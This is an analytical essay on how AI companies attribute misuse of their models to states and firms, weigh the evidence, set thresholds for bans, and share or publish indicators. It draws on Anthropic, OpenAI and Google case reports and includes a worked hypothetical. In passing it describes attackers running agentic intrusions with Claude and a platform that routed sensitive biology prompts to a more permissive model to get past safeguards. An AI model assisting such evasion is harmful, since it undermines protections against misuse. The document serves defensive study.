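- The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors.
- Its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security.
- Its operators mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off.
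- They appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday.

Klein added that there was more evidence he couldn't reveal.

The overlaps could be strong or weak evidence depending on what overlapped, which Klein didn't specify. A private server that only Chinese state hackers had used before would be strong evidence, while an address in a commercial VPN would be very weak evidence. Even a strong overlap implicates the Chinese state only if analysts attributed the earlier intrusions correctly.

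The working hours are better evidence of the operators' location here than in a fully scheduled operation, because a human had to start each attack and approve its main steps. But they can't distinguish China from Taiwan, Singapore or the Philippines, which share its time zone. The group's inactivity on the holiday might narrow the possibilities. Suppose the group was idle on one weekday in 20 for unrelated reasons, and that operators who follow the Chinese calendar would certainly stop for the holiday. Inactivity that day would then be 20 times as likely for operators who follow that calendar as for those who don't. It would be weaker evidence against Taiwan or Singapore if they observe the same festival.

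Neither clue is much evidence of state sponsorship, since private companies in China keep similar hours and close on the same days. The evidence for sponsorship is mainly the overlaps and the targets, though many intelligence services would like to get into technology companies and government agencies.

CyberScoop described the group as previously unknown, so Anthropic apparently couldn't match it to any one earlier actor. It could still have high confidence about who sponsored the group, because analysts can be fairly sure that an intrusion is the work of Chinese state hackers without knowing which team did it.

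In September 2026, Anthropic called the same case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". "Suspected" sounds much less certain than "high confidence". Anthropic didn't explain the change, which may just be looser wording.

### What the critics disputed

Some criticisms of the November report were about who was responsible, and others were about how much Claude had done without human help. The report could be wrong about either one and still be right about the other. For example, the same Chinese group could have been behind the operation even if Claude had done only half of the work.

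Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, addressed the second claim. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had really sped up or how often humans had to step in. Murray doubted that Claude Code would have worked as reliably as the report suggested.

Klein conceded to CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part and that humans did it. Humans also reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next stage. Anthropic's 80–90% figure therefore covers running the attacks but not building the system, and the company hasn't published how it calculated the figure. Klein still thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without Claude.

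More general doubts about what a model can do have become less plausible. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing several groups whose agents attacked multiple victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. But these cases don't help establish whether China was behind the 2025 campaign.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Because the report included no indicators, other security companies also could not compare the attackers' addresses with their own records of Chinese groups, which would have directly tested Klein's claim about overlaps. Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques is mainly an objection to the campaign's novelty, but such tools also do little to identify the group.

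A security consultant quoted by The Stack criticised the attribution directly, objecting that Anthropic hadn't given even an "attribution hint". This is a fair description of the full report. Klein gave some hints in his interview, but none that an outsider could check.

In response to the complaint about indicators, Klein said Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This probably protected many potential victims, since large technology firms defend many other organisations. But a chemical manufacturer with its own small security team might still have had no way to search its network for the intruders. Private sharing could also support the attribution if a recipient compared the indicators with its own data and published the result, but CyberScoop's article doesn't quote any recipient that had done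 this.

Two other critics found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why they needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, expected such a group to build something in-house, where an American company couldn't watch it. She suggested that these hackers had wanted to be seen.

This objection does concern the attribution, because it suggests that a Chinese state group was an unlikely culprit from the start. The best answer is that Chinese groups evidently do use American models, despite the risk of being noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found several China-based actors using Gemini in late 2025, including UNC795, which used it on multiple days a week.

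Under Saade's theory that the hackers wanted attention, China would still be responsible, since the suggested motive was to send Washington a message. Saade didn't draw this conclusion, but if a group wants to be noticed, investigators should put less trust in clues that are easy to stage, such as keeping office hours and taking a day off.

### How later claims compare

Anthropic's later attributions vary more in how they are worded and graded. The table compares several of them with GTG-1002 and with OpenAI's "Data Center Bandwagon" case. "None cited" means the provider's report cites no outside support for that claim.

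| Case and claim | Grade | Published support | Outside corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: a Chinese state-sponsored group | High | None in the full report; overlaps, targets and working hours in an interview | None cited |
| GTG-20006: consistent with reporting on Midnight Blizzard | None | A Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets | Public reporting, including Microsoft's on the hotel WiFi method |
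| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking spies, likely in Changsha | None | Two operators' studies, one's internship and job search | None cited |
| GTG-14010: a contractor for Chinese state security | Low | Work in Chinese, choice of targets, draft bids for government clients | None cited |
| GTG-14022: a contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium | Official-style briefings, a manual, daily output | None cited |
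| GTG-14022: two account clusters, one actor | High | Shared infrastructure, not described | None cited |
| GTG-84002: officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | High | A file naming senior officials as recipients | None cited |
| GTG-04001: a Russian state-directed operation | None | Work for a radio station, ties to Russian state media | Investigators confirmed the individuals' identities |
| "Data Center Bandwagon": a private Chinese company with provincial government clients | None, but "likely" | Prompts in Chinese, uploaded work reports | None cited |

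A confidence grade may cover only part of a claim. In GTG-14010, the attempt to recruit informants in Syria, Anthropic had low confidence that the user was a contractor and not part of a state security organ. It also described the operation as aligned with the Chinese government, but did not grade its confidence in that. Someone who saw only "low confidence" might wrongly think Anthropic doubted the connection to the government.

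The published evidence favours a contractor over an intelligence officer. The user drafted bids and brochures for surveillance systems aimed at government bureaus, which a vendor would need and an officer normally wouldn't. The user also singled out people with family in Xinjiang, and Anthropic points out that only China's domestic security services could pressure those relatives. This targeting ties the work to the state but is equally consistent with an officer or a contractor.

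Anthropic gave a similar claim about GTG-14022 a higher confidence grade, although its published evidence supports that claim less well than the low-confidence one. The user produced briefings for officials, processed 15 to more than 30 foreign articles a day and kept an operating manual. Some documents recommended measures that only a government could take. This suggests that the readers were officials, but a government office could have written the same briefings for itself. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence of a contract.

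In GTG-20006, Anthropic wrote that its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group APT29. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz", and the targets included Ukrainian officials, drone manufacturers and people connected to American foreign policy. Another Russian intelligence service might well choose the same targets, so this evidence could be consistent with APT28 too, which makes "consistent with" a weaker claim than it sounds. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic calls the actor a state espionage operator, which is a broader claim and easier to support.

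Anthropic gives unusually specific details about the people in GTG-10007 but names no sponsor. Two of the operators were studying computing at a university in Hunan. One had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The internship doesn't show that Sangfor knew about the operation, and the operator probably didn't work for QiAnXin yet.

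Other evidence in the case is mixed. The group collected American military documents and wrote them up like intelligence reports, which suggests a government reader. But Anthropic also found that the group's hands-on intrusions targeted only victims in China, which might be the work of students practising, criminals or a police contractor. Anthropic was probably right to describe the operators without naming an organisation or state behind them.

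Anthropic had high confidence that GTG-84002, the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, was linked to UAE government officials. A "link" could mean that the officials ran the operation, paid for it or were going to read the results. In its heading, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the operation was "UAE-directed". The doctrine file named the officials as recipients, but a consultant who hoped to win them as clients could also have written it.

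Anthropic also found that the user had funded a network of about 300 fake accounts and ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council that avoided any mention of the UAE. This makes a speculative pitch less likely, because few consultants would spend so much before finding a client. But the published evidence better supports saying that the operation was run "for UAE officials" than that it was "directed by" them.

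OpenAI described the "Data Center Bandwagon" users as likely members of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, but gave no separate confidence level. The users had uploaded reports about their own work, including how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case the platform removed some. These reports are good evidence of an organised team, because someone inventing a cover story would have little reason to write them. OpenAI did not name the company or its clients, so outsiders can't check the identity of either.

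In its "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't establish the users' precise affiliation, even though they used the vocabulary of China's public security system. Many people outside the police, including contractors and former officers, know that vocabulary.

### Matching accounts to groups already known

Google is better placed than most AI providers to name an actor because it also investigates intrusions. It owns Mandiant and runs Gmail, which intruders often target, so it may have years of evidence about a group before that group first uses Gemini.

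Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't explain how it matches Gemini users to these groups. It could make the match if a user connects from a server that a group uses for phishing, or asks Gemini to fix code from a private tool that Mandiant has found on victims' machines. The targets can also match, as they did for UNC6418, the unidentified actor that researched particular email accounts in Gemini and then sent phishing emails to all of them.

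A match between the targets a user asks about and the targets of a campaign can be very strong evidence that the user is connected to the campaign. Suppose a campaign emails 200 of 10,000 plausible targets. If an unconnected user had picked three of the 10,000 at random, the chance that all three would receive an email is about 0.02³, or eight in a million. If the three were famous officials, each with a 50% chance of being a target of any such campaign, the chance would be one in eight. The evidence is stronger if the user asked about the addresses before the emails went out, because the user can't have copied them from news of the attack.

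The UNC6418 match links the Gemini user to the phishing but doesn't identify anyone. Google still describes UNC6418 as unattributed.

Google could name the state behind APT42's use of Gemini because it had already attributed the group's earlier activity to an Iranian government-backed actor. The group used Gemini to find official email addresses, research possible business partners and turn a target's biography into a persona the target might respond to. It also used Gemini to debug and develop malicious tools. Many criminals do the same things, so the requests alone would hardly identify the user. If the earlier attribution were wrong, Google would have named the wrong sponsor for the Gemini activity too.

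Google words weaker matches more cautiously. It described some Gemini activity as only "likely associated" with APT41, a Chinese group. Temp.HEX, another Chinese group, used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets there in a campaign, but Google didn't see it attack the same people. Even with its large archive, Google couldn't connect HONESTCUE, the malware that uses Gemini to write code, to any group it knew.

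A provider without this archive has to rely on companies that have one. Microsoft did much of the work for OpenAI's first attributions in 2024. Anthropic began an investigation in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI about suspicious activity. The tip led to an account that produced batches of 50 political tweets, but Anthropic couldn't identify the organisation responsible.

A provider that reuses another organisation's indicators should record their dates, because addresses get reassigned. It should also keep the original confidence level when it repeats a group's name. If Microsoft considers a server only possibly connected to a group, the provider shouldn't firmly attribute every account that used the server to that group.

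Security companies can also start from an intrusion and infer that the attacker used AI. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's November report with one from the security company Volexity that included indicators. Volexity was highly confident that a group it calls UTA0388 used language models, based on the pace and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Those clues don't show which model the group used, but a provider that had banned the group's accounts could confirm that. Volexity could in turn show the provider what happened to the victims.

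### When agreement counts as support

When two companies name the same group, one may have relied on the other's conclusion. Their agreement makes the attribution much more likely to be right only if they reached it separately.

Suppose a security company thinks there is an 80% chance that Group A runs a server. An AI provider learns the server's address, searches its own logs and finds an account whose user clearly controls the server. The provider can be 80% sure that the account belongs to Group A, and it publishes this attribution, describing it as consistent with the security company's finding.

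For a reader who began with even odds, the probability is still 80%, because nobody has learned anything new about who runs the server. Counting the two reports as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 4 twice, giving 16 to 1, or 94%.

Suppose the account also contains source code for a private tool, and this is five times as likely if Group A is the user as it is if somebody else is. The odds that the user is Group A rise from 4:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. This increase is justified even though the investigation started from a borrowed address, because the security company's estimate didn't depend on the code.

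Anthropic doesn't say whether it found the GTG-20006 accounts through other companies' indicators. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the same method of stealing data through hotel WiFi. Anthropic shares intelligence with industry partners, so Microsoft could have started from an Anthropic tip despite publishing first. If the companies discovered the method separately, their reports strongly support each other on what the intruders did. But Anthropic's agreement strengthens the attribution to Midnight Blizzard only if something in the accounts pointed to that group in particular.

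The attribution of GTG-04001 has better outside support. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip that started Anthropic's review, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. The project had also reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station in 2017. It was investigating before Anthropic looked, so its sources can't have included Anthropic's account records.

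The tip may have influenced what Anthropic expected to find, but the prompts and files in the account were new evidence. Anthropic doesn't publish what tied the account to a particular person, so outsiders can't tell whether a colleague at the station used it. The confirmed identities also don't establish that the SVR was in charge, which would take evidence about Politology's chain of command.

GTG-54009 shows a less obvious way for support to become circular. Anthropic attributed a surveillance platform to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, or someone acting for it, and found that the user's work closely matched the leaked S2T brochure that Forbidden Stories described in 2023. Anthropic regards the match as independent corroboration of the journalists' investigation. That is correct if something else in the account, such as an email address or an internal document, identified S2T. But if Anthropic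 named S2T because the work resembled the brochure, the resemblance can't also confirm the name. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how it identified the company.

Two news articles on AI misuse repeat a company's attribution but give a reader no more reason to believe it. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) gives useful background on the war in Sudan, but its account of the operation comes from Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* summarises Google's report and adds other companies' names for the groups, such as Mustang Panda for Temp.HEX.

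### Whether to trust the companies

The argument for attribution by AI providers is that they have evidence nobody else has. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats that even governments can't. Without a leak, outsiders would rarely obtain documents like the work reports uploaded in OpenAI's case or the doctrine file in the UAE case.

The main objection is that the provider decides how much of this evidence others see. A security researcher writing as djnn, quoted by The Stack, said that very little in Anthropic's November report was verifiable. Security companies also keep evidence secret, but other firms can often examine the same malware or servers. Only the provider has the prompts, and a quoted prompt or screenshot is hard to authenticate without access to the provider's systems.

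AI companies also have reasons to influence how an operation is described. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he had an interest in the argument too. The accusation is a reason to scrutinise the claim that Claude did 80–90% of the work, because a more capable and dangerous model helps the case for regulation. It is less relevant to who the hackers were, because a criminal gang that used Claude as effectively would have been an equally good argument for controls.

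Accusing China in particular can serve commercial and political interests. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. OpenAI presents its June 2026 report as part of an effort to build "democratic AI", and the "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts opposed building data centres that OpenAI needs. Politicians could use the report to dismiss Americans' ordinary worries about their electricity bills. OpenAI did acknowledge that people already had these worries and that the campaign had reached almost nobody. Its interest in data centres also doesn't explain the uploaded work reports, unless OpenAI made them up or badly misread them.

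Some attributions go against the interests of the company making them. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic. Three months later, Anthropic publicly linked UAE officials to a covert campaign, which is unlikely to have pleased that investor. This is modest evidence that investors don't decide whom Anthropic names. Anthropic also named companies from France and Turkey, and admitted that its safeguards had failed in several cases.

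It is harder for readers to check how a company chose which cases to publish than whether it made them up. None of the case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report names an American organisation as the operator. This might reflect who misuses Claude, whom Anthropic investigates or what it chooses to publish. Even if every attribution in the report is correct, readers can't use these hand-picked cases to work out which countries are responsible for most misuse.

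Accused governments generally deny involvement. China rejected both Mandiant's APT1 report and Anthropic's September 2026 report. Al-Monitor notes that the UAE denies supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's war. That denial doesn't address the claim that UAE officials were behind a Claude account.

A general denial is weak evidence because a government would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible. A specific denial can be more useful. If a government said that an official named in a report had left office a year before the campaign, journalists could check the date.

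## How sure a provider must be to ban, share or publish

A provider can ban an account without knowing who runs it. In the GTG-17001 case, Anthropic couldn't attribute the anti-torpedo work to a specific company or person. It banned the account anyway, because designing weapons broke its usage policy and the user was in China, where Claude isn't available.

A provider can often ban a user for whichever violation is easiest to prove. In May 2026, Anthropic banned two venom and toxin researchers for getting around its regional restrictions. It did not have to decide whether their research was meant to produce medicines or weapons.

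Other actions depend on other claims:

| Action | What the provider must believe |
|---|---|
| Ban an account for its own conduct | The account broke the rules |
| Ban a linked account | The same actor controls both accounts |
| Warn another company | The other company may see the same misuse |
| Inform a government | Somebody may be in danger, or a serious crime may be under way |
| Name a party publicly | That party carried out, employed or sponsored the operation |

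Attribution can still make bans more effective. Anthropic tries to trace the proxy accounts used for distillation to a particular organisation so that it can act against the whole campaign rather than one account at a time.

### Weighing two kinds of mistake

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *W* the cost of acting wrongly, and *M* the cost of failing to act when the claim is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when:

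***p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)**

Suppose a provider suspects that a new account belongs to a phishing gang. If a wrong ban does 1 unit of harm and a missed ban does 4, the provider should ban the account when the probability that it belongs to the gang is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The choice of unit doesn't affect this threshold, since only the ratio of the harms matters. If the probability is 30%, banning the account has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and leaving it open has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the provider should ban it.

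Now suppose the provider is deciding whether to name the company behind the gang. A false accusation would do 9 units of harm and staying silent about a guilty company would do 1, so the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. If the provider is 80% sure, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from naming the company and 0.8 from staying silent. The provider should therefore not name it, even though 80% would be more than enough for a ban.

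A provider weighing the harm of not acting should count only the harm that acting would prevent, which may be less than it hopes. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude. It also worked with partners to take down the relay networks and shared its findings with governments and the affected AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

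If a ban prevents only a quarter of the harm, the 4 in the phishing example becomes 1, and the threshold for banning rises from 20% to 50%. But a ban can have other benefits. Anthropic learned more about the platform after the operator returned, including that the developer had written a test to check that sensitive biology prompts went to a more permissive model instead of Claude.

### What the rule leaves out

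The rule compares acting now with not acting at all. If new records are due tomorrow and could change the probability a lot, it may be better to wait a day.

It also ignores steps between a ban and doing nothing, such as asking for proof of identity. Suppose that in the phishing example, an identity check costs an innocent user only 0.1 and prevents half of the harm from a guilty one. At a probability of 25%, the expected costs are:

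- Do nothing: 0.25 × 4 = 1.00
- Ban the account: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75
- Check identity: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.575

With these losses, an identity check is the best choice when the provider is between about 5% and 31% sure, and a ban is best only above that. Having this milder option raises the threshold for a ban from 20% to 31%.

Appeals reduce the harm of a wrong ban, but only for people who file them. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, receiving about 52,000 appeals and overturning about 1,700 bans, so roughly 3% of appeals succeeded. That rate doesn't show how many bans were wrong, because some innocent users never appeal and some guilty ones do.

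A low threshold can be hard on innocent people. If the threshold is 20%, about four in five of the accounts just above it belong to people who did nothing wrong. The rule treats their losses and the provider's as interchangeable, although an innocent user may lose an account they need for work while the provider loses one customer among millions. Some people may also come under suspicion repeatedly, such as students who share computers or people who need a VPN to avoid censorship.

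### A worked case

In this invented case, a provider investigates six accounts after finding that account 1 has written phishing emails to journalists at an exiled newspaper.

- **Accounts 2 and 3** have also written phishing emails to the journalists.
- **Account 4** is a week old and has only translated two public news articles.
- **Account 5** belongs to someone doing statistics homework. It shares a commercial VPN exit with account 1 and nothing else.
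- **Account 6** belongs to a company that sells booking software to dentists. The company accidentally published its API key, and for one weekend somebody used the key to continue a list of targets that account 2 had left unfinished.

Accounts 1 to 4 share a device and a long, rare prompt file. The weekend sessions in account 6 also used the file.

**Linkage.** The investigator starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that any given account belongs to the same operation as account 1. As in the earlier record-linkage example, the prompt file has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, which raises the odds for account 4 to 1 to 2, or 33%. Unrelated people rarely share a device, but a seller who supplied the file might also rent customers a computer to connect through, so the investigator gives the device a ratio of only 20. That raises the odds to 10 to 1, or 91%.

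Account 5 matches on the VPN exit, which multiplies the odds by 20, but lacks the prompt file, which halves them. Its probability is about 0.1%.

For account 6, the investigator has to assess the weekend sessions separately from the owner's. The odds that the phishing operation ran a given session start at 1 to 100,000, and the prompt file raises them to 1 to 20. The investigator then multiplies the odds by 1,000 because the weekend sessions continue the unfinished target list, which was private. That brings the odds to 50 to 1, or 98%, that the phishing operation ran these sessions. This result is not evidence against the software company.

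Accounts 1 and 2 are often active at the same time, and their users comment on each other's drafts. The investigator thinks it likely (about 75%) that a team operates both accounts, but has low confidence in this estimate because one person could be playing both parts. The investigator has no evidence of anyone's name.

The investigator estimates a 60% probability that the operation was sponsored by the government of the country the newspaper's journalists fled. The newspaper has often criticised that government, and the prompt file mentions a "Monday report for the ministry". Confidence is low here too, because a contractor looking for work or a group of volunteers could have written the same line.

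The investigator uses the costs from the phishing example to choose an action for each account.

| Account | Probability of link to account 1 | Confidence in that estimate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | Not applicable | Ban for phishing |
| 2 and 3 | At least 91% | Moderate | Ban for phishing |
| 4 | 91% | Moderate | Ban as a linked account and allow an appeal |
| 5 | 0.1% | High | None |
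| 6 | 98% for the weekend sessions | Moderate | Cancel the stolen key, tell the owner and keep the account open |

Only the ban on account 4 depends on linkage. The probability for account 5 is too low even for an identity check, so the investigator should also leave it out of anything the provider shares. The case against the government is at 60%, well below the 90% needed to name it.

Much of this follows published practice. In its weapons cases, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the actor. These apparently included eight accounts in GTG-27005 that the drone engineers had used only for ordinary freelance work. However, the engineers had also hidden that they were in Russia, which could justify a ban by itself. Anthropic has also graded its confidence in linkage separately from its confidence in the kind of organisation involved, as in GTG-14022. OpenAI may temporarily suspend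 an account that appears compromised, to protect its owner. In this example, cancelling one key protects the owner without interrupting the dentists' bookings.

The example takes its distinction between likelihood and confidence from American intelligence practice. The numerical probabilities, the cost thresholds and the separate grade for sessions that use a stolen key are its own adaptations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives numerical thresholds in its case reports, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence either company requires before banning a linked account.

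### Passing evidence to other companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors rarely stick to one platform and that some use several AI models for different parts of an operation. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps in GTG-15001 used Claude for its fake personas' conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other providers, each of which may have seen only its own part.

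A provider needs much less evidence to share a tip than to impose a ban, as long as the recipient checks the tip. Anthropic's Kenyan investigation started with a tip from OpenAI about an actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement. The tip led Anthropic to GTG-54004, a single actor who used Claude to make batches of tweets look like spontaneous public comments.

Many of the tweets praised Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The actor used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, which suggests the actor was a marketer for hire. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and didn't learn who the actor was.

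Anthropic still removed the account. OpenAI's tip gave it a reason to look, and its own records supplied the evidence of misuse. If OpenAI had been wrong, the main harms would have been some wasted investigator time and an unnecessary look at an innocent person's conversations. That possible loss of privacy is a reason to send only the details the other company needs.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a formal sharing agreement that the industry group's members signed in March 2025. Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can share information about weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats, which the forum defines as attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them.

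This definition fits stolen keys better than it fits political tweets. Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI's tip about Kenya went through the forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared information in all three categories, under rules meant to protect confidentiality and comply with competition law. It doesn't report how many warnings they exchanged or what resulted from them. The forum plans to try sharing with companies outside the group, which would help when an actor moves to a non-member's model.

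The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some of this sharing. It lets companies voluntarily share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2025). Companies that do so get protections including limits on liability and exemptions from public-records requests (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*).

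A malicious domain clearly fits the law's purpose, but a list of accounts that wrote misleading tweets may not. The protections are also temporary. Congress has extended them several times, most recently until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If they lapse, companies could become more reluctant to share.

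### Telling a government

A provider can warn a government without identifying who misused the model. In GTG-30005, an actor linked to Iran used Claude to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces, including a list of personnel taken from photo captions. Anthropic shared this with government authorities. The ships and sailors were at risk regardless of which Iranian organisation had asked for the handbooks.

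Thresholds are harder to set for violence by individuals. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its usage policy but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, Canadian police alleged that this person had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to the Canadian government why the company had not referred the account. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, method and time of an attack. It would refer the account under the new criteria.

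One terrible outcome shows how much harm a missed referral can do, but it doesn't prove that the old threshold was wrong. If a missed referral does 999 times as much harm as a mistaken one, then under the rule a provider should report at any probability above 0.1%. Police could then receive hundreds of unfounded reports for every sound one, and might stop taking them seriously. The rule doesn't account for this effect because it applies to each case separately.

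O'Leary also disclosed that the perpetrator had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding people who return after a ban, but the company found this account only after the person's name became public.

Governments can also ask providers for data. Under OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests, American authorities generally need a subpoena, court order or similar document to get registration details and other records that don't include a user's conversations. For the conversations, they need a warrant or its equivalent. Foreign authorities may have to go through a treaty or another arrangement between governments. OpenAI makes an exception if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

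Officials can ask OpenAI to preserve data for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. They may need to, because a legal request can take longer than the provider normally keeps its records.

OpenAI usually notifies users before it discloses their data. It may delay the notice if someone has compromised the account, since it could reach the thief. In the worked case, the provider should therefore contact the dental software company through a channel the thief can't read.

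### Why Anthropic withheld names

Anthropic didn't name the research institutions or countries in its biological cases, and it withheld some details of the organisms and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it wasn't accusing them of intending harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them.

Work on how a virus evades the immune system can help people design vaccines or make a virus more dangerous, so a conversation about an experiment may not reveal its purpose. The scientist may not know it either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

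Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science. An institution's name would therefore be poor evidence that a particular scientist was doing something wrong.

When a provider withholds names, outside biologists can't check whether an institution had already published the research, which would make the work look less suspicious. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic reduced the risk of keeping quiet by giving its findings to governments, which could investigate without exposing the scientists to the public.

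A report can identify someone without naming them. Anthropic described one user in its Russian state media case as a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a job that few people can have held. A provider that isn't sure enough to name a person should also check whether a job title, university or employer would identify them.

### What to publish

Published indicators let other people test part of an attribution. In GTG-54002, Anthropic released a technical identifier shared by about 70 fake news sites, along with a sample of the sites. Researchers can use these to check whether the sites belong together, but not to find out who paid for the articles.

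Publication can also reveal links that no single company could have found. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) credits a public report by Anthropic with helping OpenAI connect an influence operation on Claude to "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Private sharing might have revealed the same link, but only if someone had known which company to tell.

The main objection is that indicators can expose innocent people. In the worked case, a defender who blocked the VPN exit would also block the student, and most of the network addresses in account 6 belong to the dental software company. Even a harmless-looking list needs an explanation. When Anthropic published hashtags that a surveillance company's software had tracked, it warned that they were not indicators of the actor, since anybody might use them.

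Actors also learn more about avoiding detection from some indicators than from others. A phishing domain reveals less about the provider's methods than a prompt file does, because everyone who received the email has already seen the domain.

Anthropic divided the evidence in its dating app case along these lines. It published the studio's domains, a network address, and the names of apps and their software packages. It told Apple and Google, which could remove the apps, who the app-store publishers were and how the apps had evaded review. This seems better than sharing everything privately, as Anthropic did with the indicators for GTG-1002, because it gives small companies and independent researchers something they can use.

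In the worked case, the provider should warn the newspaper first, then publish the phishing domains and a description of the emails. It can give the prompt file to other AI companies in confidence, with the dates it saw the file and a note that a seller may have supplied it to other people. It should leave the student and the dental software company out of both the public and the confidential report, and state that it doesn't know who sponsored the operation.
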